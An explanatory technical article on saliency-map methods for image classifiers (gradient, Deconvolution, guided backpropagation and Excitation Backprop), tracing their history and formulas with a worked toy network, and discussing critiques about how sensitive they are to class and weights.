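# Deconvolution and Excitation Backprop as saliency methods, and what weight-randomisation tests showed about them

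## How a backward pass turns a classifier's score into a saliency map

Deconvolution (2013) and Excitation Backprop (2016) are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Both send a signal backwards through the network, from the score for one class down to the pixels. This produces a saliency map, an image-shaped array of values for how much each pixel or region matters to that score. Since 2018 researchers have tested such methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers and comparing the maps before and after.

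A saliency map can help someone check whether the animal or the grass behind it led a classifier to label a photograph "gazelle". If the map highlights the grass, the classifier may have learned a shortcut from its training pictures that needs fixing. Saliency maps are still widely used for this kind of question in computer vision (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*).

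### From pixels to logits

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for a colour picture. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a nonlinear function. In the networks discussed here, that function is nearly always the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A unit is called active when its output is positive.

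A convolutional network uses filters to avoid the enormous number of weights it would need if every unit had its own weight for every pixel. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 3 × 3, that slides over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so its output is large wherever the local pattern fits the weights. Max-pooling, applied between some of the layers, keeps only the largest value in each small block (often 2 × 2). This shrinks the grid, so each unit in later layers depends on a larger patch of the original image. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (Hadji and Wildes, 2018) gives the usual account that early layers respond to edges, later ones to parts of objects and finally to whole objects.

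The top layers of the network are dense, meaning that every unit takes input from all units of the layer below. The last dense layer outputs a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The network's weights and biases start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. For each labelled picture, the training program measures how wrong the output is. It then uses backpropagation (the chain rule of calculus, applied layer by layer from the output down) to find how the error would change with each weight and bias, and changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The designers choose the number of layers, the size of the filters and the places for pooling beforehand. Training does not change these, so everything the network has learned is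 in its weights and biases.

### The gradient as a map

Backpropagation also yields the simplest saliency map, but here it differentiates a class's score (its logit) instead of the error, and does so with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses this derivative to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the score of a given class. If the score were a linear function of the image, S(I) = wᵀI + b, the size of each entry of w would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near a particular image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score by a function of this form, where w is the gradient of the score with respect to the image at I₀. The gradient has one entry for each pixel and colour channel, and each entry is the rate at which the score changes as that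 input value increases.

Simonyan and colleagues got one value per pixel by taking the absolute value of the gradient in each colour channel and keeping the largest. Computing the map requires a single backward pass.

They ran this on a network with five convolutional layers (64 filters in the first, 256 in each of the others), a dense layer of 4,096 units and 1,000 logits, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. The training labels named the object but gave no location. They then used the maps to seed a segmentation program and drew boxes around the objects it found. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, these boxes had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on boxes. So the gradient carries information about where the object is, though the segmentation program also helped by using colour to find the object's outline.

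The backward pass through a filter is easiest to see when the convolution is written as a matrix. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) gives an example in which an image of 4 × 4 pixels becomes a vector of 16 numbers, and the convolution becomes a matrix, mostly zeros, that turns those 16 numbers into 4. The backward pass multiplies by the transpose of this matrix, which turns 4 numbers into 16. Dense layers work the same way. At a max-pooling layer, the signal returns to the position that held the maximum, and the other positions in the block get zero because small changes there would not have altered the output.

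A ReLU unit has a derivative of 1 when it is active, because it passes small changes in its input straight through, and 0 when it is inactive, because its output stays at zero under small changes. The backward pass therefore uses a record of which units were active in the forward pass, called the forward mask, and zeroes the signal at all the others. The mask depends on the image but not on the sign of the backward signal, so a negative value passes through an active unit unchanged.

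Put together, these rules make the gradient a product of matrices. In the notation of Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, with the pooling layers left out and no mask on the logits, the map for class k in a network of n layers is

W₁ᵀ M₁ W₂ᵀ M₂ … Wₙ₋₁ᵀ Mₙ₋₁ Wₙᵀ vₖ

The product runs from right to left. The vector vₖ has a 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere, so it selects the logit for class k. Multiplying it by Wₙᵀ gives the output weights for that class. Each M is a diagonal matrix containing its layer's forward mask, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. Each Wᵀ carries the signal back one layer until it reaches the pixels. The biases drop out because they are constants, but they still affect which units are active.

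The chosen class enters this formula only through vₖ, at the far right. For a given picture, everything to the left of vₖ is the same for "cat" and "dog", so the two maps can differ only if some of the difference between the two classes' vectors remains after multiplication by every matrix.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A toy network illustrates the formula and can be reused in all the later comparisons of methods. Its "image" has two pixels, with values (2, 1). Both pixels feed into each of three ReLU units, whose outputs feed into two logits, A and B. The network has no biases.

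| Unit | Weights on the two pixels | Weighted sum | Activation | Forward mask | Weight to A | Weight to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The logit of A is −1·1 + 2·3 + 1·0 = 5 and the logit of B is 1·1 + 1·3 − 2·0 = 4, so the network picks A.

The gradient map of A starts from its output weights (−1, 2, 1). The forward mask sets the last entry to zero because unit 3 was inactive, which leaves (−1, 2, 0). Multiplying by the transposed first-layer weights gives −1·(1, −1) + 2·(1, 1) = (1, 3). The same steps for B give 1·(1, −1) + 1·(1, 1) = (2, 0). Raising the second pixel from 1 to 1.1 confirms the second entry of each map, since the logit of A goes from 5 to 5.3 while that of B stays at 4. Without the forward mask, the map for A would be (−1, 4), with the wrong sign on the first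 pixel.

These maps also show why it matters which quantity one differentiates. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit rather than the softmax probability. They explained this choice when discussing a related technique, noting that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. In the toy network, brightening the first pixel raises A's logit but raises B's twice as fast, so A becomes less probable. The gradient of A's probability would point in the direction (−1, 3).

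Programs rescale saliency maps before displaying them, so comparing two maps requires a measure that ignores overall brightness, such as cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It equals 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The gradients for the two classes, (1, 3) and (2, 0), have a cosine similarity of 2 / (√10 · 2), or about 0.32, so the two maps clearly differ.

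### Why the maps look noisy

Gradient maps of real photographs are often noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) show one for a picture of a gazelle, where the bright dots are somewhat denser around the animal but many look random to a human eye. They listed several possible reasons for this, which researchers have debated since.

One limitation of the gradient is that it is purely local. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes saturation, in which a feature can change the prediction substantially but still get a gradient near zero because the function is flat at that image. The toy network shows a mild case of this. The map for B gives the second pixel a score of 0, yet increasing that pixel from 1 to 3 switches unit 1 off and raises B's logit from 4 to 5.

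Another reason is that a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient can jump when a unit switches on or off. In the toy image, raising the second pixel from 1.9 to 2.1 changes the map for A from (1, 3) to (2, 2). A real network has many more units that can switch. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives for one pixel along a path between two images that people can't tell apart. The derivatives fluctuated widely, even though the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

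The dots may instead be real, with the network relying on scattered pixels. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tried to rule this out. They pasted a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels into the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained a network on the result. The patch held no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed, yet the gradient maps were not zero there. Kim and colleagues call such maps untruthful. That seems too strong, because a nonzero gradient means that the logit does respond to those pixels. The experiment instead shows that a network can respond to pixels that are useless for its task, and Kim and colleagues warn that not all the noise need be of this kind.

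Some of the graininess in a saliency map comes from the network's architecture. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves two pixels at a time. Each pixel is multiplied by only one of the weights, so the gradient of the summed output is a regular checkerboard whatever the picture. In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues traced similar patterns in a standard 50-layer network to max-pooling. They found much the same trend in an untrained copy, so training cannot be the whole cause. They also report that filtering out the finest detail improves the maps' scores on tests that delete or restore the highlighted pixels.

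Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, are warier of cleaning up saliency maps. They trained otherwise identical networks with smoother or sharper versions of the ReLU, and the sharper versions produced grainier maps. They argue that the grain reflects the network's use of fine detail, and that a map smoothed afterwards describes a different, smoother function. The two groups measure faithfulness differently, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they support opposite views on whether the grain is worth keeping. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as open.

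Users wanted pictures they could read, and averaging is one way to get them. Another is to change the training. Lunk and colleagues study why networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image chosen to cause errors, have sparser gradient maps. A third approach is a modified backward pass, which leaves the network unchanged but replaces the gradient with another layer-by-layer rule for carrying the score down to the pixels. Deconvolution and Excitation Backprop both use this approach.

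Such a rule is no longer the derivative, so it doesn't guarantee that the map depends on the network's weights, as the gradient does by construction. If the toy network's output weights for a class are (a, b, c), the gradient map at this image is (a + b, b − a), so any change to a or b changes the map. The weight c has no effect because unit 3 is inactive. Under a modified rule, this kind of dependence has to be checked, and a pleasing picture is no evidence of it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed that visual appeal had often guided the design of new methods. They argued that a map meant for debugging a model should be sensitive to the model's parameters, since these encode what it learned from the data.

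## The deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation, 2010 to 2015

The deconvolutional network began as a way to learn visual features from pictures without labels, and only later became a tool for looking inside a classifier. In 2010 Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks*, described a network whose layers build an image from the top down. Each layer has a set of filters f and, for every image, a set of feature maps z, which are grids of numbers marking where each filter's pattern occurs. Convolving the maps with their filters and adding up the results should reproduce the image y. No forward pass computes the feature maps. A program has to search for the ones that minimise

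(λ/2) · ‖Σₖ zₖ ∗ fₖ − y‖² + Σₖ |zₖ|

The left-hand term measures how badly the maps reproduce the image, the right-hand term adds up the sizes of the maps' entries, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The penalty on size is there because many sets of feature maps give the same image. Suppose the image is (1, 0), and each pixel is the sum of two neighbouring entries in a three-entry feature map, which amounts to a filter with weights (1, 1). The feature maps (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1) both reproduce the image. The absolute values of their entries add up to 1 and 2, so the penalty favours (1, 0, 0). Engineers call this process of working back from the result of a convolution to its input "deconvolution", which gave the network its name.

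Zeiler and colleagues trained one such network on pictures of fruit and vegetables and another on city scenes. Edges appeared in the first layer, corners and curves in the second, and boxes and groups of parallel lines in the third.

Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, then added max-pooling between the layers. Pooling normally discards the position of each maximum, so the value can't later be put back in its place. They therefore stored these positions, called pooling switches. If a block holds 1, 5, 2 and 3, pooling passes on the 5 and the switch records its position in the block. Unpooling puts a value from the layer above at the recorded position and fills the rest of the block with zeros.

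The switches made it possible to project a single strong activation in the top layer down to pixels. For a photograph of a woman, one such projection contained little besides her left eye, mouth and left shoulder. Once the switches are fixed, the projection is linear because it is a chain of convolutions and unpoolings with no ReLU.

### Why "deconvolution" is a misnomer

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) kept the name "deconvolutional network" but changed the operation. They no longer used the network to learn anything, and instead attached it as a probe to an ordinary trained classifier. The probe carries a signal down through transposed filters, the same operation that the gradient's backward pass uses, and does not search for feature maps.

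Transposing a convolution does not undo it. In the example above, the convolution turns (1, 0, 0) into (1, 0), but the transposed convolution turns (1, 0) into (1, 1, 0). Convolving (1, 1, 0) then gives (2, 1) instead of (1, 0). *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* advises against the word "deconvolution" for this reason.

The advice came too late to stop the term from spreading. Shi, Caballero and colleagues (2016), in *Is the deconvolution layer the same as a convolutional layer?*, trace it from Zeiler's early papers into Caffe, a widely used software package, and then, after the success of the 2013 paper, into networks that segment images, estimate motion or generate pictures. They list half a dozen other names for the same layer. *Reverse Convolution and Its Applications to Image Restoration* (2025) still reminds readers that transposed convolution is not a true reverse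 of convolution.

In the saliency-map literature, "deconvolution" or "DeconvNet" means the whole procedure of Zeiler and Fergus, of which transposed convolution is only one step. Shi and colleagues note that a layer that stores its pooling positions differs from a plain transposed convolution.

### The method of 2013

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know which pattern in an image caused a particular unit in the middle of the network to respond.

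1. Run the image through the classifier and store the switches at every max-pooling layer.
2. Choose one activation in the layer of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool, using the stored switches.
4. Apply a backward ReLU, which sets negative values of the signal to zero.
5. Convolve with the transposed filters (the same filters, flipped vertically and horizontally). This gives a signal for the layer beneath.
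6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the signal reaches the pixels.

They justified the backward ReLU by arguing that a valid reconstruction of a feature map should have no negative entries, since the forward ReLU leaves none in the feature map itself. This treats the backward signal as a copy of the activations in the layer beneath. A gradient is a different kind of quantity, and a negative gradient means that more activity in one unit would reduce the activity of another.

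In a footnote to the version published in 2014, Zeiler and Fergus mention that they tried rectifying with the forward mask and that the pictures came out "significantly less clear". So they chose their rule partly by how the results looked, a habit that Adebayo and colleagues criticised in 2018.

Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged that some of a projection's clarity comes from the switches, which are specific to one image and so make the projection resemble a small piece of it. They took the structures in the projection to be weighted by how much each contributed to the activation. They also argued that, because the network had learned to tell classes apart, the projections implicitly show which parts of an image help it do so. They did not test this last claim separately in the paper. The switches alone can make a projection resemble the image, and later work found that such maps do largely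 recover the image.

### What they saw with it

Zeiler and Fergus examined a network with five convolutional layers and two dense layers before the softmax, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. For a random selection of feature maps, they found the nine strongest activations across the validation set. They projected each activation down to pixels separately and printed the result beside the image patch that produced it.

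They saw corners and combinations of edge and colour in layer 2, textures such as mesh and lettering in layer 3, dogs' faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects, such as keyboards, in varying poses in layer 5. For one feature map in layer 5, the nine patches seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections highlighted the grass behind the objects.

They also repeated the projections at different points in training. The lower layers settled after a few passes through the training set, while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

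Zeiler and Fergus best-known use of the method was to diagnose problems in AlexNet, the network with which Krizhevsky and colleagues had won the 2012 ImageNet challenge. The first-layer filters covered very coarse and very fine patterns with little in between. The projections from the second layer showed aliasing, false regular patterns that arise when a filter samples an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus traced the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4, which moved the filters four pixels at a time. They reduced the stride to 2 and the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7. The share of validation images whose correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 18.1% in their own copy of AlexNet to 16.5%.

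This is decent evidence that the pictures were useful, but weaker evidence that deconvolution was. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so anyone can display them as small images without a backward pass. Deconvolution was needed only to reveal the aliasing in the second layer. Because both settings changed together, the lower error doesn't show which fault had mattered.

Zeiler and Fergus ran one direct check on the projections. They slid a grey square over a test image and recorded how the strongest layer-5 feature map responded at each position. Its activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection. The three examples they printed support the projection's location, but they are weaker evidence for the detail inside the region, because the square hides all of it at once.

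### One difference from the gradient

A few weeks after the first version of the paper, Simonyan and colleagues compared the method with the gradient layer by layer. At a convolutional layer both convolve the signal with the flipped filter. At a max-pooling layer the gradient goes back to the position of the maximum, which is exactly what the switch records. The two part ways only at the ReLU. (Zeiler and Fergus add that their method also skips a normalisation step that their classifier applied on the way up.)

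Simonyan and colleagues called the difference at the ReLU slight and regarded the gradient as a generalisation of deconvolution, since one can start it from any layer, including the class scores. Deconvolution can also start from any layer, because dense layers have transposes too. Zeiler and Fergus were interested in convolutional features, but others soon applied the rule to dense layers.

A year later, *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced a third rule, guided backpropagation, which applies both the forward mask and the backward ReLU. In the formulas below, R is the signal that arrives at a ReLU unit from above, X is the unit's weighted sum in the forward pass, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The other columns apply each rule to the small network with pixels (2, 1).

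| Rule | Signal passed down | Signal below the three units, for A | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | R · 1(X > 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (1, 3) | (2, 0) |
| Deconvolution | R · 1(R > 0) | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 3) | (2, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | R · 1(X > 0) · 1(R > 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |

All three start from the class's output weights, which are (−1, 2, 1) for A. Zeiler and Fergus would start from the activation, here the logit of 5, but this only multiplies the whole map by 5.

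Deconvolution removes the −1 because it is negative but keeps the 1 for unit 3, even though unit 3 was inactive and contributed nothing to the logit. Multiplying by the first-layer weights gives 2·(1, 1) + 1·(−2, 1) = (0, 3). Guided backpropagation removes both the −1 and the 1, so only unit 2 remains and the map is 2·(1, 1) = (2, 2). For B the output weights are (1, 1, −2). The only negative entry belongs to the only inactive unit, so all three rules remove it and the three maps agree.

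Neither modified map for A shows how fast the logit changes with each pixel. Guided backpropagation scores the two pixels equally, although A's logit rises three times as fast with the second pixel as with the first. Deconvolution gives the first pixel a score of zero. Both rules also discard the size of unit 1's negative output weight for A. If that weight were −10 instead of −1, A's logit would fall from 5 to −4 and the gradient would become (−8, 12), but neither modified map would change.

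Because of the backward ReLU, the deconvolution map for a sum of logits need not equal the sum of their separate maps. The gradient of the sum of the two logits is (3, 3), which is the sum of their separate gradients. Deconvolution also gives (3, 3) when it starts from the summed output weights (0, 3, −1), but its separate maps add up to (2, 3). Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged as a general shortcoming that their method shows one activation at a time and not the joint activity of a layer. Adding up the projections of single units can't fix this.

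This small network has one hidden layer and no pooling, so it shows how the rules work but does not reproduce the failure that researchers later found in deep networks. If anything, it makes deconvolution look better than it is. The maps for A and B have a cosine similarity of 0 under deconvolution, 0.32 under the gradient and 0.71 under guided backpropagation, which would make deconvolution the most sensitive of the three to the choice of class.

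### What happens without pooling

In a network without pooling, and with [ ]⁺ for the backward ReLU, the deconvolution map for class k is

W₁ᵀ [W₂ᵀ … [Wₙᵀ vₖ]⁺ … ]⁺

Unlike the gradient's formula, this one contains no forward masks, so the image does not appear in it. In the small network, changing the pixels from (2, 1) to (1, 3) turns unit 1 off and unit 3 on. The gradient for B changes from (2, 0) to (5, −1), but the deconvolution maps remain (0, 3) and (2, 0), as they would for any image. In a network with max-pooling, the image can influence the map only through the pooling switches and the size of the starting activation.

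In a paper mainly about network design, Springenberg and colleagues replaced each max-pooling layer with a convolution with a stride of 2 and found that this did not reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, their version with twelve convolutional layers ranked the wrong class first for 41.2% of validation images, against 40.7% for AlexNet, and had about a sixth as many parameters as AlexNet. They then tried to use deconvolution to see what this network had learned, but without max-pooling there were no switches to use.

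Deconvolution without switches worked well for the first three layers, where it gave one clean pattern per filter, independent of any photograph. In higher layers it produced no sharp or recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues attributed this to the invariance of those layers. A unit that responds to dogs in many poses has no single picture that excites it most, so a reconstruction must be based on a particular image.

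Guided backpropagation gets its information about the image from the forward mask, the pattern of active ReLUs, which takes the place of the switches. It keeps the backward ReLU to block negative gradients, which come from units that reduce the activation under study. The "guidance" in the name is this extra signal from the higher layers. "Striving for Simplicity", which introduced the method, states that deconvolution and guided backpropagation both compute an "imputed" gradient rather than a true one.

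To compare the methods fairly, Springenberg et al. needed switches, so they replaced the strides in the trained network with 2 × 2 max-pooling. Guided backpropagation produced strikingly cleaner images in the highest layers. It worked equally well with and without switches, while deconvolution failed completely without them. Because the network had not been trained with pooling, the comparison may have put deconvolution at a disadvantage. As a control, they repeated it on CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet trained with max-pooling, and guided backpropagation again produced cleaner images.

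The control resolves the concern about pooling, but all the comparisons were based on how the pictures looked, for four images per network. One would expect guided backpropagation to produce clean pictures whether or not it is faithful to the network, because it discards more of the signal than either of the rules it combines. Its success still made it the usual representative of this family of methods, and Adebayo and colleagues put it, rather than deconvolution, through their randomisation test in 2018.

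### Showing a feature and explaining a decision

Zeiler and Fergus studied what excites a given unit, which can be quite different from what produces the logit for a label such as "gazelle". In one of their test images, a picture of a car, the strongest feature in layer 5 responded to the lettering on the car's side, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct class the most. In another, the strongest feature responded to people's faces, but the classification depended on the dog.

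To study what the network's decisions depended on, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of the image with a grey square instead of using deconvolution. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the network classify the image as "tennis ball".

Other researchers soon used backward passes of this kind to explain a network's decisions as well. Simonyan and colleagues had done so from the beginning, and Springenberg and colleagues also started from logits for some of the pictures in which they compared the three rules. By 2016 this was routine. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, published software that offered all three rules and illustrated them on the class outputs of VGG-16, a deeper network with 16 layers of weights. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*,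 a survey by Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), still describes deconvolution by its original purpose, finding the pattern that activates a specific neuron, and lists it as applying only to convolutional layers.

The later criticism applies mainly to using the maps to explain decisions. A unit in a middle layer depends on only part of the image, so even a map that merely copies that part shows the user where to look, and nine such maps side by side may reveal what the patches share. A logit depends on the whole image, and a map that copies all of it gives no reason for one class over another. The criticism also affects the original use to some extent, since the discovery of the grass relied on the projections leaving out the objects in front of it.

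Around 2016 the evidence for these maps as explanations was still almost entirely visual. Grün and colleagues judged from two photographs, of an indigo bunting and a saxophone, that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest view of the features important for the classification. They used two more photographs to compare four networks, ranging from AlexNet (41.8% error) to ResNet-101 (23.4% error), and observed that the more accurate networks had more sharply focused maps. They took this as a sign that such maps help to explain why some networks perform better. But the four networks also differ in depth, filter size and pooling, and any of these can change how sharp a map looks regardless of what the network has learned.

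## Excitation Backprop, 2016

Zhang, Lin and colleagues, at Boston University and Adobe Research, presented *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2016 and published a longer journal version in 2018. They tested whether the method's saliency maps could locate a named object in a cluttered photograph, using a classifier trained on labels alone, without boxes or outlines. This task had a right answer, whereas Grün and colleagues judged saliency maps by eye that same year.

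Excitation Backprop was designed partly to explain a classifier's decisions, but also to steer the network's "top-down attention" so that it would locate whatever object the user asked for. Later critics tested it as an explanation, which is somewhat different from its original purpose.

### From winner-take-all to a random walk

Attention is top-down when a goal directs it, as when someone scans a table for their keys. Tsotsos, Culhane and colleagues (1995), in *Modeling visual attention via selective tuning*, proposed a model of how a layered visual system might do this. An upward sweep first computes every unit's response. A downward sweep then starts from one chosen unit at the top, and the units that feed it compete. The inputs to the winners then compete, and so on down to the image. Tsotsos, Liu and colleagues (2005) later applied the model to moving objects in *Attending to visual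 motion*. The main features they list include selection from coarse to fine and inhibition of signals that would interfere with the attended item.

This competition is all or nothing, so it gives a binary map in which each unit has either won or lost. Zhang and colleagues wanted graded maps that could capture subtle differences between one class and another. They turned the competition into a lottery, where each winner draws the next winner at random from its inputs, and inputs that contributed more have better odds. A unit's marginal winning probability is its overall chance of being drawn:

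P(j) = Σᵢ P(j | i) · P(i)

The sum runs over the units i in the layer above that take input from unit j. The probability of a single draw, P(j | i), is based on two assumptions. The first is that no unit has a negative response, which the ReLU guarantees. The second is that each unit detects some visual feature and responds more strongly when the detection is more confident. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier visualisation studies for the second assumption, including that of Zeiler and Fergus, so the method relies slightly on the deconvolution pictures.

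With aⱼ for the activation of unit j and wⱼᵢ for its weight to unit i, the conditional winning probability is

P(j | i) = aⱼ wⱼᵢ / Σₖ aₖ wₖᵢ if wⱼᵢ is positive, and 0 otherwise

where the sum includes only the inputs k with positive weights. The weight expresses how much unit i looks for feature j, and the activation how strongly that feature is present in the image. Zhang and colleagues call connections with negative weights inhibitory and leave them out, because an input that can only lower a unit's response has no claim to have excited it. If none of the inputs with positive weights is active, all the probabilities are zero and the signal ends there.

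One can picture a walker who starts at the chosen class and steps down one layer at a time, choosing each step by these odds, until the bottom layer. Mathematicians call this an absorbing Markov chain. If Q is the matrix of step probabilities between the units above the bottom layer, the expected number of visits to each of them is an entry of

I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

A feedforward network has no loops, so the walker visits each unit at most once, and the expected number of visits to a unit equals its marginal winning probability. Working down layer by layer gives the same result without building this large matrix.

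The random walk also makes the map linear in its starting distribution. If half the walkers start at one class and half at another, the map is the average of the two classes' maps. The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop depends on this linearity, which Deconvolution lacks because of its backward ReLU.

### Five steps for each layer

For a convolutional or dense layer, the calculation takes five steps. The example below applies them to the top layer of the small network for logit B, with pixels (2, 1).

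1. Set all negative weights to zero. B's weights (1, 1, −2) become (1, 1, 0).
2. Run the layer forward with these weights and without the bias. The activations (1, 3, 0) give 1·1 + 1·3 + 0·0 = 4.
3. Divide each upper unit's winning probability by this result. B starts with probability 1, so the quotient is 0.25.
4. Send the quotients backwards through the same non-negative weights. This gives (0.25, 0.25, 0).
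5. Multiply by the activations of the lower layer. The winning probabilities of the three units are (0.25, 0.75, 0).

The same steps carry these probabilities down to the pixels. Unit 1 has a positive weight only on the first pixel, so that pixel receives all of unit 1's 0.25. Unit 2 weights both pixels equally, but the first is twice as bright, so unit 2's 0.75 splits into 0.5 for the first pixel and 0.25 for the second. Adding each pixel's shares gives (0.75, 0.25) as the map for B.

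For A, unit 2 is the only active unit with a positive weight, so its winning probability is 1. That probability splits two to one between the pixels, so the map for A is (0.67, 0.33).

These two maps have a cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.32 for the gradient and 0.71 for guided backpropagation. The classes differ mainly in the effect of unit 1, which raises B and lowers A. Excitation Backprop discards the negative weight to A, and most of what remains passes through unit 2 for either class. Sixt and colleagues later showed that adding more layers tends to make such maps even more similar.

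The sharing-out also makes the map independent of the size of some weights that the rule keeps. Any positive weight from unit 2 to A would give the same map, because no other active unit has a positive weight to A. Like deconvolution and guided backpropagation, the rule also doesn't use the size of unit 1's negative weight to A.

Steps 2 and 4 are an ordinary forward and backward pass through the layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate that the method takes about twice as much computation as plain backpropagation, though they save time by stopping early.

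### Other kinds of layer, and why the signal stops before the pixels

The signal passes through a ReLU unchanged. The method needs no forward mask because step 5 gives inactive units a probability of zero. Max-pooling works as it does for the gradient. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the five steps apply and the more active positions get larger shares. Some networks of the time had a local normalisation layer, which rescales each response by a positive factor that depends on its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues ignore this factor and pass the signal on unchanged.

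The 2016 paper gives no rule for some layers found in later networks. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.excitation_backprop*, from a library of saliency methods, adds rules for two of them. It passes the signal unchanged through batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each feature map. At a skip connection, where a residual network adds a block's input to its output, it splits the signal in proportion to the two terms. If one term is negative, its share is negative and the other's exceeds 1, so the rule still runs but the shares are no longer probabilities.

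Zhang and colleagues stop the signal at an intermediate layer because the first assumption fails at the pixels. Classifiers usually receive their pixels with the average value subtracted, so pixels darker than average are negative. The small network's pixels are positive, so its maps could extend to the pixels. To make a map, Zhang and colleagues add up the winning probabilities of all the feature maps at each position and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

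The choice of layer affects the map. In the paper's example of a tabby cat, the upper layers of VGG-16 mark large areas imprecisely, while the lower layers pick out small features more exactly. The layer for each network was chosen by its accuracy on a held-out set of images.

For activation functions that can go negative, such as tanh, "Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop" proposes shifting the activations so that none is below zero. The paper's formula adds the function's minimum value, but a negative minimum, like that of tanh, has to be subtracted instead.

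### The z+-rule

The same rule appears under other names in two methods that set out explicitly to explain decisions. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, shares out a quantity called relevance from the output downwards. Deep Taylor Decomposition, by Montavon and colleagues, derives its rules from Taylor expansions of the individual units. In the notation of Sixt and colleagues, the z+-rule gives input j of unit i the share

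[wᵢⱼ hⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [wᵢₖ hₖ]⁺

where h stands for the activations and [ ]⁺ sets negative values to zero. Excitation Backprop applies the zeroing to the weight alone, whereas here it applies to the product of weight and activation. As long as activations are never negative, the two come to the same thing.

One of LRP's rules calculates positive and negative shares separately, multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, and subtracts the second result from the first, with α − β = 1. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves only the positive shares and gives the z+-rule. Deep Taylor Decomposition uses the z+-rule for every layer whose inputs come from a ReLU.

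The three methods differ at the two ends of the network. At the output, LRP starts from the value of the logit, which would be 5 for A, whereas Excitation Backprop starts from a probability of 1. This only rescales the map. At the input, Deep Taylor Decomposition has special rules for pixels, where Excitation Backprop stops. The calculation in between is identical, so findings about the z+-rule in those layers hold for all three methods.

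Written with matrices, the map for a class is

P₀ · P₁ · P₂ · … · Pₙ₋₁

P₀ is a row vector with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere, and each matrix holds the conditional winning probabilities of one layer. As with the gradient, only the vector depends on the chosen class. Unlike the gradient's matrices, these have no negative entries, so contributions from different paths cannot cancel each other.

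### Zebra and elephant

Zhang and colleagues noticed the weak class sensitivity themselves. They gave GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. The maps for "zebra" and "elephant" should have highlighted different animals, but the elephant map also highlighted the zebra. They attributed this to winner neurons shared by the two classes.

"Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop" addresses this by subtracting a second map. For each class, it defines a dual unit whose input weights are the negatives of the class's weights, so "elephant" gets a counterpart "non-elephant". Units that are prominent in both maps should cancel, and those that favour the elephant should remain. The dual unit uses exactly the connections that Excitation Backprop drops for the class.

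If P̄₁ is the top layer's matrix with all weights negated, the map of the dual unit is P₀ · P̄₁ · P₂ · … · Pₙ₋₁. Everything after the top layer is the same for both maps, so the difference is

P₀ · (P₁ − P̄₁) · P₂ · … · Pₙ₋₁

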